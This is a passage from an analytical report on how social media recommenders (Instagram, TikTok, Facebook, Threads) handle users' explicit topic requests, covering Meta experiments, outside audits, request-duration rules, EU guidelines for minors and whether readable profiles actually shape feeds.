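On Reels, deliberate signals such as likes favored the requested topics, while viewing time and skips favored other videos. A ranker tuned to likes would show more of the requested videos, since a thousand of them would bring about 116 likes, compared with 99 for a thousand others. A ranker tuned to viewing time would show fewer, because people spend as long on 900 other videos as on a thousand requested ones, and so would a ranker tuned to avoid skips.

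A ranker that combines likes and viewing time has to set an exchange rate between them. Let *D* be the average viewing time for other recommendations, and let a like be worth *x* seconds of viewing. The average requested video then scores higher when:

0.1155*x* + 0.9*D* > 0.0990*x* + *D*

This simplifies to *x* > 0.1*D* / 0.0165, or about 6.1*D*. If people watch other recommendations for ten seconds on average, a like has to count for more than about 61 seconds. An engineer would then conclude that the requested videos made the feed worse if they valued a like at 30 seconds, but better if they valued it at two minutes.

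The comparison is not a randomized experiment, so the request itself may not explain the difference in viewing time. Other recommendations were chosen largely for predicted engagement, whereas many requested videos were boosted, so some loss of viewing time is expected. Requested videos may also be shorter. When the interest is new, the recommender has little data on which pottery videos suit this person, and about an eighth of the matches were off topic. Any of these factors could cause extra skips.

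The additional likes are ambiguous too. Someone who has just asked for pottery may press "like" to confirm the request rather than to show they enjoyed the video. Lower viewing time may even be a benefit if the other videos hold people longer than they want, as in Kleinberg's model of impulsive viewing. Asking people afterwards whether they were glad to have seen each video would help separate these explanations.

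The requested videos look much better when compared with search results, but that comparison is less useful for judging the feed. People often open a search result, see that it is wrong and move on, so a high skip rate is normal in search.

### Suggested buttons and a blended score

Meta's other system, Shape Your Feed, produces its request scores with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. According to the August 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues, the model scores a whole list of candidates at once, in about a third of a second. It gives positive scores to posts on wanted topics and negative scores to posts on disliked ones. The system then applies its cutoff and blended formula, but Xu and colleagues do not report the cutoff or the weight.

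Xu and colleagues tested whether Meta's existing predictions of who would press "Show More" or "Show Less" already captured what people said they wanted, in which case the new model would have had little to add. They compared the predictions for posts that matched people's stated preferences with the predictions for posts that did not. The first two rows below give the 90th percentile of each prediction, the value that only a tenth of posts exceeded.

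| Measure | Matching posts | Mismatching posts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of "Show Less" | 0.208 | 0.199 |
| Predicted chance of "Show More" | 0.289 | 0.212 |
| Posts the new model classified correctly | 79.4% | 99.4% |

The "Show Less" prediction was slightly higher for posts that people had asked for. The "Show More" prediction was also higher for those posts, as it should be. Xu and colleagues say the "Show More" prediction fails to separate the two groups, which seems a little harsh for a gap of 0.077, though a single percentile can't show how much the groups overlap.

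Part of this failure may come from the comparison. The model's overall accuracy of 98.85%, combined with the figures in the table, implies that only about 3% of the posts matched. Most of the others were probably unrelated to anything the person had mentioned, and people have little reason to press "Show Less" on an unrelated post. The low match rate also makes the accuracy less impressive, since a model that always answered "no match" would be right about 97% of the time. The 79.4% recall is a better guide, and it means the model missed about one matching post in five. On 1,029 examples labeled by people, it missed about one in four.

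Xu and colleagues then ran a several-month A/B test with adults in the United States and Canada. Although Shape Your Feed accepts typed and spoken requests, the test excluded both. People could respond only by tapping buttons beside a post. A language model had written some of these buttons to suggest specific reasons, such as a subtopic or a style. The control group had the ordinary ranking and fixed options such as "spam". A third group had the new buttons without the new ranking. The table shows changes relative to the control group, and asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

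| Measure | New buttons only | Buttons and new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the controls | +3.30%* | +2.90%* |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% | −1.70%* |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% | −2.74%* |
| Consumption of new interests | −0.029% | +0.16%* |

People preferred the specific reasons, which accounted for 76% of their choices. But collecting better feedback did not significantly improve the feed until the system also used it to rank posts. Both test groups had the same buttons, which is good evidence that the new ranking caused the improvement.

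The improvement was small, with about 3% fewer dislikes. This average probably understates the benefit to people who tapped the buttons, since it appears to include people who never did. Xu and colleagues don't report viewing time, so we can't tell whether people watched less of what they had chosen, as they did on Instagram.

The results also do not show how well the feed would follow a typed request. When someone taps "less of this topic" under a post, the system receives a specific post and a predefined reason. A typed request such as "fewer disaster videos, but keep the local warnings" requires much more interpretation.

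### Audits from outside the companies

Meta's researchers could randomize users and remove parts of the system, but they also chose the measures of success. Outside auditors can usually observe only what appears in a feed. Most of their audits test buttons that predate the current text boxes and let users ask to see less of something.

Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022) used data from 22,722 volunteers and included a randomized experiment on YouTube. Engadget reported that "Don't recommend from channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "dislike" 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. The two most effective controls excluded a source or deleted behavioral evidence, while the other two recorded an opinion without specifying how recommendations should change. In Mozilla's separate survey of more than 2,700 people, respondents commonly felt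 that the controls did nothing.

A recent audit of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found a much stronger effect. The researchers found a way to copy one automated account's viewing history to another, so they could start several accounts from the same history and change only how each behaved afterwards.

In their first experiment, they gave an account a history of interest in cooking videos, then ran copies of it through 200 more videos each. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed when the copies kept watching them, 16% when the copies skipped them, and 4.75% when the copies marked them "Not Interested". The 4.75% share was not significantly different from the share in an account with no history.

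The last group directly tests conflicting signals, because those accounts watched each cooking video before marking it. They gave TikTok the same positive signal as the accounts that only watched, plus an objection, and the objection outweighed the watching. Someone who finished the flood clip and then asked not to see another would be sending a similar mix of signals. Each account pressed the button only about ten times, since a share of 4.75% works out to about ten cooking videos per account.

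The result was less consistent in the main experiment, which Kaplan and colleagues ran five times for each of three topics. In a final phase, some accounts stopped objecting and began watching the topic again. The researchers counted a relapse if one of these accounts then saw significantly more of the topic than an account that kept objecting.

| Topic | Button reduced the topic more than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
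|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) reports that unwanted topics may return within minutes once people stop pressing the button. That summary omits that the test accounts had also gone back to watching those topics. The test shows that new behavior can sometimes override an earlier objection, but not that the objection wears off by itself.

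Automated accounts allow clean comparisons but imitate people poorly. These accounts had a single interest, never replaced it with another, and objected to every video they recognized as on topic. A real user may not find the button, which TikTok puts behind a long press or in the "Share" menu. The findings may also become outdated quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) tried to repeat earlier work and found that results were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time.

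Data from real users suggests that some topics are harder to remove than others. *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) describes a Washington Post analysis of 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 American TikTok users. The Post's reporters compared the number of videos on a topic among the 50 before and the 50 after each video that a user watched or skipped. Undoing the effect of watching one full video took an average of 1.3 skips for cats or politics, but 2.2 for mental health.

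A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how the recommendation system works. The analysis was observational, so other things people did in the same session could have affected the counts. Still, it shows why skipping may be a poor substitute for a request. Users also had limited ways to state a request, because mental health was not among the 12 topics in TikTok's Manage Topics menu. One woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder said pressing "Not interested" no longer seemed to work, and she had to stop using the app for a time.

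The evidence on Instagram's older "Not Interested" button is weaker. For *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), a report from the children's advocacy group Fairplay, testers used the button on a series of videos of graphic injuries shown to a teen test account. Instagram then recommended more of them, including videos of people breaking bones. The report concludes that the button had no meaningful effect, but it describes no comparison account where testers didn't use the button, so the feed might have contained even more such videos without it. The tests also took place before Instagram launched Your Algorithm.

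These audits disagree about how well buttons work, partly because they cover different platforms, years and patterns of use. The 11% figure for YouTube and the 84% reduction in cooking videos on TikTok measure different things. None of the audits tested a typed request, so the evidence that Instagram delivers what people type comes from Meta.

### When people make no request

Cunningham and colleagues report that typically only a few percent of people use a feed's controls. At that rate, even a platform that follows every request will still mostly rank by behavior. Suppose 3% of users write a request and the topics they ask for fill a tenth of their feeds. If they use the app about as much as everyone else, requested topics make up 0.3% of everything the platform shows. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people who rarely use the controls will mostly get the ordinary ranking.

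Low use doesn't prove that people are content with the default. An internal Meta document from 2021 compared two versions of a setting that hides like counts: 0.72% of people turned it on when it was off by default, and 35% left it on when it was on by default. One platform at Cunningham's workshop had increased the use of its controls up to tenfold with methods such as prompts and more visible buttons. Showing people a ready-made list of interests to correct, as Instagram does, may help for the same reason. Workshop participants were less confident about text boxes, because people who seldom press a button may be even less willing to write a sentence.

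Platforms can also use the few objections they receive to improve other users' feeds. At Facebook, negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones. But when the company used light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in a post's corner, to predict dislikes and added those predictions to its ranking, a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%. The prevalence of what Facebook called "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%. Objections from a minority can evidently identify posts that many people dislike. The weak "Show More" and "Show Less" predictions in Xu's study suggest that they are less useful for learning that a particular person wants pottery.

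Platforms can also learn what people want, without waiting for them to ask, by surveying a random sample of users about a post. This avoids hearing only from those who seek out the settings. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys, although a commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes their use in recommendation as "far from pervasive". The workshop's focus on major platforms may explain the difference. Only a small fraction of users see each question, so the platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. These predictions depend partly on engagement, such as what someone has watched, even for people who never write a request or answer a survey.

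## How long a request holds against later behavior

Guo and colleagues' same-day figures show only what happens soon after a person adds an interest. Someone who asks for fewer disaster videos presumably wants the request to still apply next month, even if they have since watched a flood clip a friend sent. Whether it does depends on how the operator designed requests to last.

### Four rules for duration

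A system can follow one of four rules:

- The request expires. It has its full effect until a set date and none afterwards.
- The request fades. Its effect shrinks over time, whatever the person does.
- The system weighs the request as one more signal. It keeps its weight, but enough contrary behavior can outweigh it.
- The request stands. It holds until the person changes it, and behavior can't override it.

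The clearest example of expiry is Dear Algo on Threads, where a request lasts three days. Meta presents this limit as suited to passing wishes, such as seeing more posts during a live basketball game or fewer about a show the person hasn't caught up on. Anyone with a lasting interest has to post again every three days. PPC Land noted at the launch that Meta had not explained what happens when the three days end or how several requests from one person interact. Instagram's snooze on suggested posts lasts 30 days, and Heer (2026) complains in *Tired of Recommendation Engines* that the posts then come back automatically.

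Facebook's "Show more" button may be an example of fading. According to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), pressing it temporarily raises the ranking score of a post and others like it. That description fits either a gradual fade or a fixed end date.

TikTok's topic settings work more like one signal among several, and TikTok (2025) says they "won't eliminate any topics entirely". Facebook's written controls seem to work the same way. Trattner (2026) reports in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that, according to Meta, Facebook combines written instructions with existing signals. Later viewing could therefore outweigh the instructions.

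Edits to Instagram's Your Algorithm are standing requests. Some controls combine a firm rule with a weaker one. When someone presses "Not interested" on a recommended Instagram post, the system stops showing posts from that author but only "will attempt to demote similar content", according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*.

Instagram also offers a reset, which follows none of the four rules because it contains no request. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) explains that a person can clear their recommendations in Explore, Reels and Feed, and that the system then personalizes recommendations again based on the content and accounts they interact with. A reset discards the old evidence that someone watches flood clips, but if they finish the next one they see, the system can start to infer the same interest again.

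### When a suppressed topic returns

Suppose a feed shows a topic whenever its score is above 0.3, and a person's viewing gives disaster videos a behavioral score of 0.6. The person asks not to see them. The system subtracts 0.5 for this suppression, and the subtraction halves every week. After *t* days, the score is:

score = 0.6 − 0.5 × 2^(−*t*/7)

The score starts at 0.1, well below the cutoff. The topic returns once the subtraction is smaller than 0.3, which happens when 2^(−*t*/7) falls below 0.6:

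*t* = 7 × log₂(1 / 0.6) ≈ 5.2 days

Nothing the person did in those five days suggests a change of mind. The topic comes back because the request now carries less weight, while their earlier viewing counts as much as before.

If the user watches a flood clip from a friend on the first day after the request, and this raises the behavioral score to 0.7, disaster videos return about 2.3 days after the request, when the subtraction falls below 0.4. If the user watches the clip on the third day instead, disaster videos return immediately, because the subtraction has shrunk to 0.37 by then.

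The table compares the four rules, assuming each watched video adds 0.1 to the behavioral score. The expiring request excludes the topic for three days, and the request that the system weighs as a signal always subtracts 0.5.

| Rule | No disaster videos watched | One watched on day 1 | Three watched on day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expires after three days | Returns on day 3 | Returns on day 3 | Returns on day 3 |
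| Fades by half each week | Returns after 5.2 days | Returns after 2.3 days | Returns at once |
| Counts as one more signal | Stays away | Stays away | Returns at once |
| Stands | Stays away | Stays away | Stays away |

A standing exclusion keeps unwanted content from returning, whether because time has passed or because of what the user watches later. A permanent subtraction prevents only the return caused by time, so it can look just as reliable for weeks and then fail after the user spends an evening watching flood coverage.

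The fading request would last longer if the behavioral score faded too. If that score also halved every week, the total would never rise above 0.1. Even if the score took three weeks to halve, the total would peak at about 0.25 and the topic would stay hidden. A request therefore fails when it fades much faster than the behavioral score. A designer could avoid this by making the two fade at similar rates, although new viewing could still bring the topic back.

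Temporary requests work better for adding a topic than for removing one. Suppose pottery has a behavioral score of 0.1, and a request adds 0.5, which halves every week. Pottery stays above the cutoff for about nine days. If the person watches three pottery videos in that time, the behavioral score reaches 0.4, and pottery remains in the feed after the request has faded. But while a temporary request hides disaster videos, the person can't skip them, so the system collects no new evidence to replace the old record.

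### Standing edits and the feedback loop in CLEAR

CLEAR lets people's edits override its later inferences by storing the two separately. Guo and colleagues write that inferred interests change as new activity arrives and may expire when the evidence for them gets too old. When the system updates a profile, it merges new inferences with earlier ones but does not change the person's additions and removals. If someone removes disaster videos and then watches ten of them, the system should not put the topic back in their profile.

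What the user watches still has an effect, because it enters the ordinary behavioral history. The designers rely on this when a user adds an interest. The user's responses to the first pottery videos train the ordinary recommender to supply more, and the system resumes its own searches if that supply later falls. The designers call this loop "import, teach, harvest, and re-teach".

An interest that a user adds can stay in their profile after it stops affecting the feed. The ranking boosts for a new interest are temporary, and under an earlier policy the system also stopped fetching videos specifically for an interest once it reached a certain age. Users could not tell from their settings that this had happened. In a seven-day randomized test, Guo and colleagues replaced the age limit with a rule that favored the interests a person had seen least recently. The share of active interests for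 which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds rose by 8.3% relative to the old policy.

The loop can work against a request to remove an interest. The flood clips the person finished before removing the topic remain in their history, so the ordinary recommender may keep predicting that they will watch more, and a filter has to catch the videos it suggests. If the filter misses a video about storm chasers and the person finishes it, that view becomes new evidence for recommending similar videos. The precedence rule keeps the topic out of the profile, but the system can keep the videos out of the feed only if it recognizes them.

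### Four weeks of suppression on Instagram

Guo and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on this problem. Instagram's existing filter removed videos after retrieval, based on the content cluster the system had assigned them to. One group of users had only this filter. For the other group, the system also lowered the ranking of ordinary recommendations that resembled a suppressed interest. The researchers measured the share of suppressed interests that still appeared in recommended videos.

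They report only relative reductions, so the last two columns of the table show what these would mean if the existing filter had let 5% or 50% of suppressed interests reappear.

| Time after suppression | Reported reduction | If 5% reappeared with the filter alone | If 50% reappeared with the filter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 11.8% | 4.4% | 44.1% |
| 7 days | 21.8% | 3.9% | 39.1% |
| 14 days | 15.3% | 4.2% | 42.4% |
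| 28 days | 24.0% | 3.8% | 38.0% |

The added demotion was still helping after four weeks. All four reductions are statistically significant, but without margins of error it is hard to tell whether the dip at 14 days is more than chance.

Without absolute rates, we can't tell whether the removed topics stayed suppressed. Nearly all of them stay away in the 5% case, but more than a third come back in the 50% case, even with the improvement. The rates could also have risen over the month. If reappearance with the filter alone went from 10% on the first day to 40% after 28 days, the improved system would have gone from 8.8% to 30.4%. Its relative advantage over the filter would have doubled even though suppressed topics became more than three times as likely to reappear.

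The measure also counts one stray flood clip the same as a feed full of them, so it shows whether a topic reappeared but not how much of it people saw. The results don't separate people who kept watching related videos from those who stopped. Comparing the two groups would show whether later behavior was weakening the request's effect or the filter was missing videos. The comparison would need careful interpretation, because people whose filters fail have more opportunities to watch. An experimenter could avoid this problem by having automated accounts all make the same request, then having a random half of them watch a few related videos.

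The TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues comes closest to such a test. In five of 15 runs, resumed watching after an objection led to a relapse.

### Should viewing be able to undo a removal?

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, argues that a reader's behavior last month should not count for more than a deliberate request made today. He imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend is tested for it. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep recommending articles about the illness.

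His argument depends on the difference between training a profile and correcting it. People train a profile whenever they use the app, often without meaning to, such as when they finish a video out of fear. When they remove an interest, they tell the system that one of its conclusions is wrong or out of date. If the system treats that correction as just another signal, more of the same ambiguous behavior can restore the conclusion they rejected, and they can't predict when.

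Trattner would therefore have an explicit pause or removal last for its stated duration unless the person deliberately changes it. Reading one related article should not end a month-long pause. He would let a softer "show less" request adapt to behavior, provided people understand what it means. Pauses and removals would apply only to unsolicited recommendations, so someone who pauses disaster videos could still follow a local newspaper and find its flood coverage through search.

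The main objection is that people change and standing rules become outdated. A person who removed disaster videos during an anxious month may later move to a town beside a river and want flood coverage, and by then they may have forgotten the request. Instagram users described 29% of the interests they rejected from their displayed profiles as transient, which shows that a description of someone's interests can quickly become outdated. The same is presumably true of descriptions that people write themselves.

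Stale removals are also harder to notice than stale additions. Someone who asked for pottery videos and then lost interest will keep seeing them and can remove the topic. Someone with an outdated removal sees no videos on that topic, and the system receives little evidence that they would now welcome it. If the system can never reconsider a removal based on behavior, the mistake could last for years.

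This is a good reason to review old requests, but a weaker reason to let viewing cancel them. The app could ask every few months whether a removal still applies, or sooner if the person searches for flood coverage several times, and let the person decide. Too many questions would be a nuisance, and people who ignore them would keep outdated rules. But cancelling a removal after a few finished clips would be worst for people who find the topic hard to resist, because they requested the removal to guard against such lapses.

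Operators would still have to interpret the request correctly. "Fewer disaster videos" is a request for a reduction, so permanently excluding them would go beyond it. Trattner distinguishes between requests to show a topic less often, to pause it for a month and to exclude it until further notice, and wants the interface to explain which one it is applying. He also proposes testing whether excluded topics return early and whether "show less" lowers a topic's frequency compared with a suitable baseline.

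### What the EU guidelines mean by lasting

The European Commission (2025) addresses how long a request holds in its guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission will use them as a benchmark when judging whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Issues Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025).

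The guidelines ask platforms to let minors reset their recommended feeds "completely and permanently", and say that minors' reports and feedback should have a "swift, direct and lasting impact" on recommendations. Platforms should permanently remove the content and contacts that a minor reports, hides or blocks, but need only make similar material less visible. A teenager who reports a flood clip should never see that clip again, but might still see other flood clips. Instagram's "Not interested" button makes a similar distinction, hiding the author and moving similar posts down.

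The Commission also says platforms should prioritize what minors explicitly tell them, including the topics they select and their survey answers. Platforms should use signals such as viewing time only after assessing whether doing so is in the minor's best interests. This favors a minor's request over their viewing, but the guidelines don't specify how much weight the request should get, how long it should last at minimum, or whether later viewing may gradually outweigh it.

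The permanent reset is similarly ambiguous. It could mean that the platform never restores the deleted history but can relearn the same interests from new viewing. It could also mean that the old interests must not return, which would require something closer to a standing exclusion. The first reading seems more natural, since a person who asks for a reset doesn't specify which topics they reject. Under that reading, a teenager who wanted to escape one topic would need a lasting suppression of it as well as a reset.

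The guidelines also partly address the worry about stale rules. Under them, platforms should let minors choose the content categories that interest them most and least when they create an account, and regularly afterward. A teenager could then revise an old request without remembering where the setting was. These recommendations cover only minors, although Trattner would like the principle of lasting effect to be developed for everyone.

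## Whether a readable profile shows how the feed works

Asking people to review their old requests is useful only if the list they review affects their feed. An app may list "pottery" among someone's interests in their settings but choose pottery videos based on their viewing history. Even if the entry is accurate, the person may wrongly take it as the reason they keep seeing those videos.

### The case for readable profiles

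Recommenders usually represent a person as an embedding, which even an expert can't read as a description of someone's taste. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski and colleagues at Google proposed using a short text instead. A system would summarize the person's ratings, reviews or viewing within a length limit, then choose items using that summary alone. They call a text "scrutable" if it is short and clear enough for the person to review and edit directly.

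They illustrate the idea with an invented movie fan who liked *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Star Trek*. The system summarizes this person as liking science fiction and movies about prison and disliking romantic comedies, so it recommends *The Green Mile* and *Felon*. The person deletes the line about prisons and adds that they enjoy refined romantic comedies and optimistic science fiction. The system then recommends *Roman Holiday* and *The Iron Giant*. A person reading the summary can see that the system wrongly inferred an interest in prisons from one prison drama, but could not have found that mistake in an embedding.

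Radlinski and colleagues expect a readable profile to let people correct errors, record an aspiration that their past behavior doesn't reflect, update the text when their life changes, and take it to another service. A longer profile captures more of a person's taste but takes more effort to check.

A readable profile shows how the feed works only if the system uses nothing but the text. If the system also uses viewing history, someone who deletes "movies about prison" may keep getting them, and the profile will no longer show why. Radlinski and his coauthors require in their proposal that the system use only the text. Instagram's system doesn't meet this requirement, because its readable profile works alongside an ordinary recommender that learns from behavior.

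### Four properties of a profile

A readable profile can have any of four properties:

- It is legible if people can read it and judge whether it describes them.
- It is accurate if what it says about the person is true.
- It is causally effective if changing it changes the recommendations accordingly.
- It is complete if it includes everything about the person that affects the recommendations.

Faithfulness, meaning that a profile reports what in fact caused the recommendations, requires causal effectiveness and completeness. It doesn't require accuracy.

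Suppose the person beside the river who watches flood clips out of fear has a profile that lists "disaster videos" as an interest. The profile is readable but inaccurate, because they dislike the videos. Replacing the entry with "pottery", which they love, makes the profile accurate, but the change has no effect if the app ranks videos entirely by watch history. If the app does fetch pottery videos in response, the profile affects the feed but may still be incomplete, because flood clips could keep arriving due to predictions the profile doesn't show.

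A profile entry that is wrong about a person's interests can still help explain their feed. If the app wrongly lists disaster videos as an interest and fetches more of them for that reason, the entry shows why those videos appear. An embedding may contain everything the recommender uses about a person, but the person can't read it.

### How accurate Instagram's profiles are

Guo and colleagues collected 7,261 ratings of displayed interests from 393 users, who judged about 88.5% of the interests accurate. The average user rated about 18 interests and rejected about two. These ratings are good evidence that the profiles are legible and mostly accurate, but they don't show whether the entries caused any recommendations, because users had no way of judging that.

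The reasons for rejection show how accuracy and faithfulness can conflict. In 41% of rejections, the interest reflected content that the person had viewed without being interested in it. Another 21% were of no personal interest, and most of the rest were the transient interests mentioned earlier. An entry based on unwanted viewing misdescribes the person, but it may be a correct record of what the system has learned from them. When the frightened viewer deletes "disaster videos", the profile describes their taste better, but it describes the feed less completely if the flood clips they finished remain in their history and still affect the ranking.

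Meta also chose to make the profiles more accurate but less complete. It required at least three supporting events for each inferred interest, which raised the share of inferred interests that matched a reference profile from 69.9% to 77.4%. But the share of reference interests that appeared in Meta's profiles fell from 46.2% to 28.7%. A language model wrote the reference profiles, so the direction of these changes matters more than the exact figures. The choice makes sense for a page that people will read, because a wrong entry is more irritating than a missing one, but an interest missing from the page may still be in the system.

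A separate test used a reference list that people had checked themselves by confirming proposed interests and adding any that were missing. About 81% of the first ten interests from Meta's model were correct, but they covered only 29% of the reference list. Ten entries can't cover a much longer list, so part of this gap comes from keeping the profile short, a tradeoff that Radlinski and his coauthors anticipated.

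The behavioral record shows a similar gap. The deployed matching method connected 54.4% of the events in people's histories to at least one interest in their profile and the other 45.6% to none. Many of the unmatched events may be stray views that reflect no lasting interest, which would justify leaving them off a list of interests. They may still influence what the ordinary recommender shows the person next.

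### What the page leaves out

Guo and colleagues state plainly that the profile doesn't expose the system's whole internal state. Someone reading it still can't see:

- **The request weight.** "Pottery" looks the same on the page whether it gets one video into the feed or twenty.
- **The candidate pool.** If no pottery videos appear, the person can't tell whether retrieval found none or ranking put them too low.
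- **Behavioral predictions.** The profile doesn't include the app's estimate that this person will finish the next flood clip.
- **Rewrites of their words.** The page displays a label but leaves out the search phrases that the system derives from it.
- **Interests that didn't make the list.** The page displays a ranked selection from a larger set that the recommender uses.

Some of these omissions are easier to defend than others. A list of every candidate video would overwhelm most people, and thousands of predictions would be no more readable than an embedding. But the rewrites are short text that an app could display. If someone asked for "fewer disaster videos, but keep the local warnings" and the system stored only "disaster videos", seeing the stored version would let them correct it before they missed a warning.

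### "Because you asked for pottery"

An app could try to fill these gaps by labeling individual recommendations with explanations such as "because you asked for pottery". Such a label can be wrong about the cause even when the video is about pottery. For this reason, Guo and colleagues record the source that supplied a video separately from the declared interest it matches. A pottery video from the ordinary recommender counts as a match even though the system never searched for it on the person's behalf.

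Such coincidences are probably common, since roughly 46% of newly added interests would have received a matching video that day without special treatment. If the app labeled every match, it would often credit the request for a video that would have appeared anyway. The app could use the source record to write a more careful label, such as "we searched for this because you added pottery". Even that label wouldn't show that the user had to add pottery to get the video, because the ordinary recommender might have supplied it a moment later.

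A counterfactual explanation is a stricter kind. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) defines it as a set of past interactions whose removal changes a person's recommendations. Its method first finds such a set, then has a language model describe it. Radlinski and his coauthors complain that explanations in this field are often after-the-fact justifications based on a simplified picture of the algorithm. Starting from a demonstrated change avoids part of that problem, though the language model could still describe the change badly.

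An example in *Why This, Not That?* (2026) shows how a plausible explanation can miss the cause. A recommender ranks *Alien* above *Braveheart* for an invented user who likes a lot of science fiction. Removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* from the user's history reverses the order. The paper's method gives much lower importance to *Apollo 13*, *Mission to Mars* and *War of the Worlds*, also in the history. "Because you like science fiction" would sound right to this user, but it would include movies that had little effect on the ranking and leave out *Halloween*, a horror film that contributed to it.

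### A test that separates text from history

Researchers can use the same reasoning to test a whole profile by changing only the text, then only the history, and comparing the resulting feeds. Suppose someone's profile and viewing both favor pottery, and the researchers replace one or both with those of a football fan. The table shows the share of pottery videos among the first 100 in three hypothetical feeds.

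| How the feed works | Nothing changed | Only text changed | Only history changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows history | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% |
| Follows only the text | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Either signal is enough | 40% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

Changing only the text tests whether the profile affects the feed. In the feed that mostly follows history, it does, but only slightly. Changing the history while keeping the text fixed tests whether the profile is complete. If the text contains everything that matters about the person, as Radlinski and his coauthors require, the feed should not change.

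The last row shows why the researchers also need to change the request and the history together. When either one is enough to bring in pottery, changing only one has no effect, and a researcher who stopped there might conclude that the feed wasn't personalized. Testing cases where the two conflict avoids much of this problem.

Feeds change from one refresh to the next, so researchers should also run the unchanged version twice to see how much the results vary. They should run all the versions at the same time, on the same catalog. They also have to keep the text fixed when they change the history, because many systems rewrite the profile as new behavior arrives. Otherwise both could change at once, and the researchers couldn't tell which had changed the feed.

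A company could run this test easily. Outsiders would find it harder, but the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues, which copied one account's viewing history to others, suggests they could do it on some platforms. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) gives AI agents 11 invented identities and changes one attribute that the platform can see, such as age, gender or location, while holding the rest fixed. An auditor could vary a typed interest in the same way.

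### Two systems with the same profile and different control

Researchers have mostly run the half of this test that changes the text, and have done so on stored data. Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024), in *TEARS*, built a recommender with an adjustable balance between the two signals. A language model summarizes up to 50 of a person's ratings in fewer than 200 words. The system turns that summary into one embedding and the ratings into another, then mixes them:

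mixture = α × text embedding + (1 − α) × history embedding

When α is 1, the system uses only the text, as Radlinski and his coauthors propose. When α is 0, it uses only the history. An app could still display the summary in that case, but editing it would not change the recommendations.

To test the effect of edits, the researchers had a language model swap each person's favorite and least favorite genres in the summary. They measured how prominent those genres became in the top 20 recommendations, on a scale from 0 to 1. Edits had more effect as α increased, but accuracy was usually highest at an intermediate value of α. The table shows accuracy on a standard ranking measure for one version of the system.

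| Dataset | History only | Text only | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (movies) | 0.264 | 0.272 | 0.282 |
| Netflix (movies) | 0.540 | 0.509 | 0.544 |
| Goodbooks (books) | 0.176 | 0.160 | 0.179 |

Recommendations based on the text alone, which the profile fully explained, were 4% to 11% less accurate than those from the best mixture. An operator who chose α for accuracy would therefore mix in the history, and people's profiles would explain only part of their recommendations.

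The researchers also varied a training step that brings each person's text embedding close to their history embedding. With this step, swapping the genres raised the formerly least favorite genre by 0.740 when the system used only the text, compared with 0.410 without the step. The rise was 0.063 in a variant that also lacked the step and joined the two embeddings differently. All these versions could show a person the same summary, so they couldn't tell from reading it how much an edit would change their recommendations.

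Penaloza and colleagues used a language model instead of real users to make all the edits, and it may write clearer instructions than most people would. The results show how an edit can affect this system, which is enough to test causal effectiveness, but the study didn't test whether people would know what to edit.

Öncel and colleagues recognized that a recommender might ignore its own text profile, so they tested their CCBR system by adding or removing one profile attribute at a time. They had two language models check a sample of the edits on fashion data, and more than 98% left the rest of the profile intact. This makes it more likely that the changes they found came from the intended edits.

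Part of the system is trained to accept either the text profile or an embedding of the person's history. When the history is known, the system can use it for greater accuracy and switch to the text if the person edits the profile. In that case, someone who read the profile without editing it would see a description of their tastes that played no part in choosing their recommendations. Edits would still change the recommendations, so a test that changed only the text would make the profile look more faithful than it was before the edit.

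### A complete profile that didn't change the ranking

The recommender that Ramos and colleagues describe in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* uses no user or item identifiers. A language model summarizes each person's reviews, and a second model predicts their rating of a movie or hotel from that summary and a text about the item. Because both inputs are readable, the profile should show everything the system uses about the person, and one might expect editing it to work especially well.

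Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, found that a readable profile didn't show how the feed worked. They confirmed the system's accuracy on the original tests, then changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery. They compared the predicted ratings of 330 movies before and after the edit, with 110 each from romance, action and crime. Ratings rose for all three genres, by 0.059 for romance, 0.066 for action and 0.086 for crime, and the differences between genres were too small to distinguish from chance. Crime movies made up 28% of the top 50 before the edit and 30% after it.

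To see how a profile can affect every rating without affecting the order, suppose each prediction is the sum of two parts:

predicted rating = *a*(profile) + *b*(movie)

The difference between the ratings of movies A and B is then *b*(A) − *b*(B), because *a*(profile) cancels out. Editing the profile therefore raises or lowers all the ratings by the same amount. It can change the ranking only through an interaction, in which a particular profile suits a particular movie. Mamie and van den Bergh estimated that the profile explained 48.5% of the variation in predicted ratings and the movie 35.5%, leaving 16.1% for the interaction.

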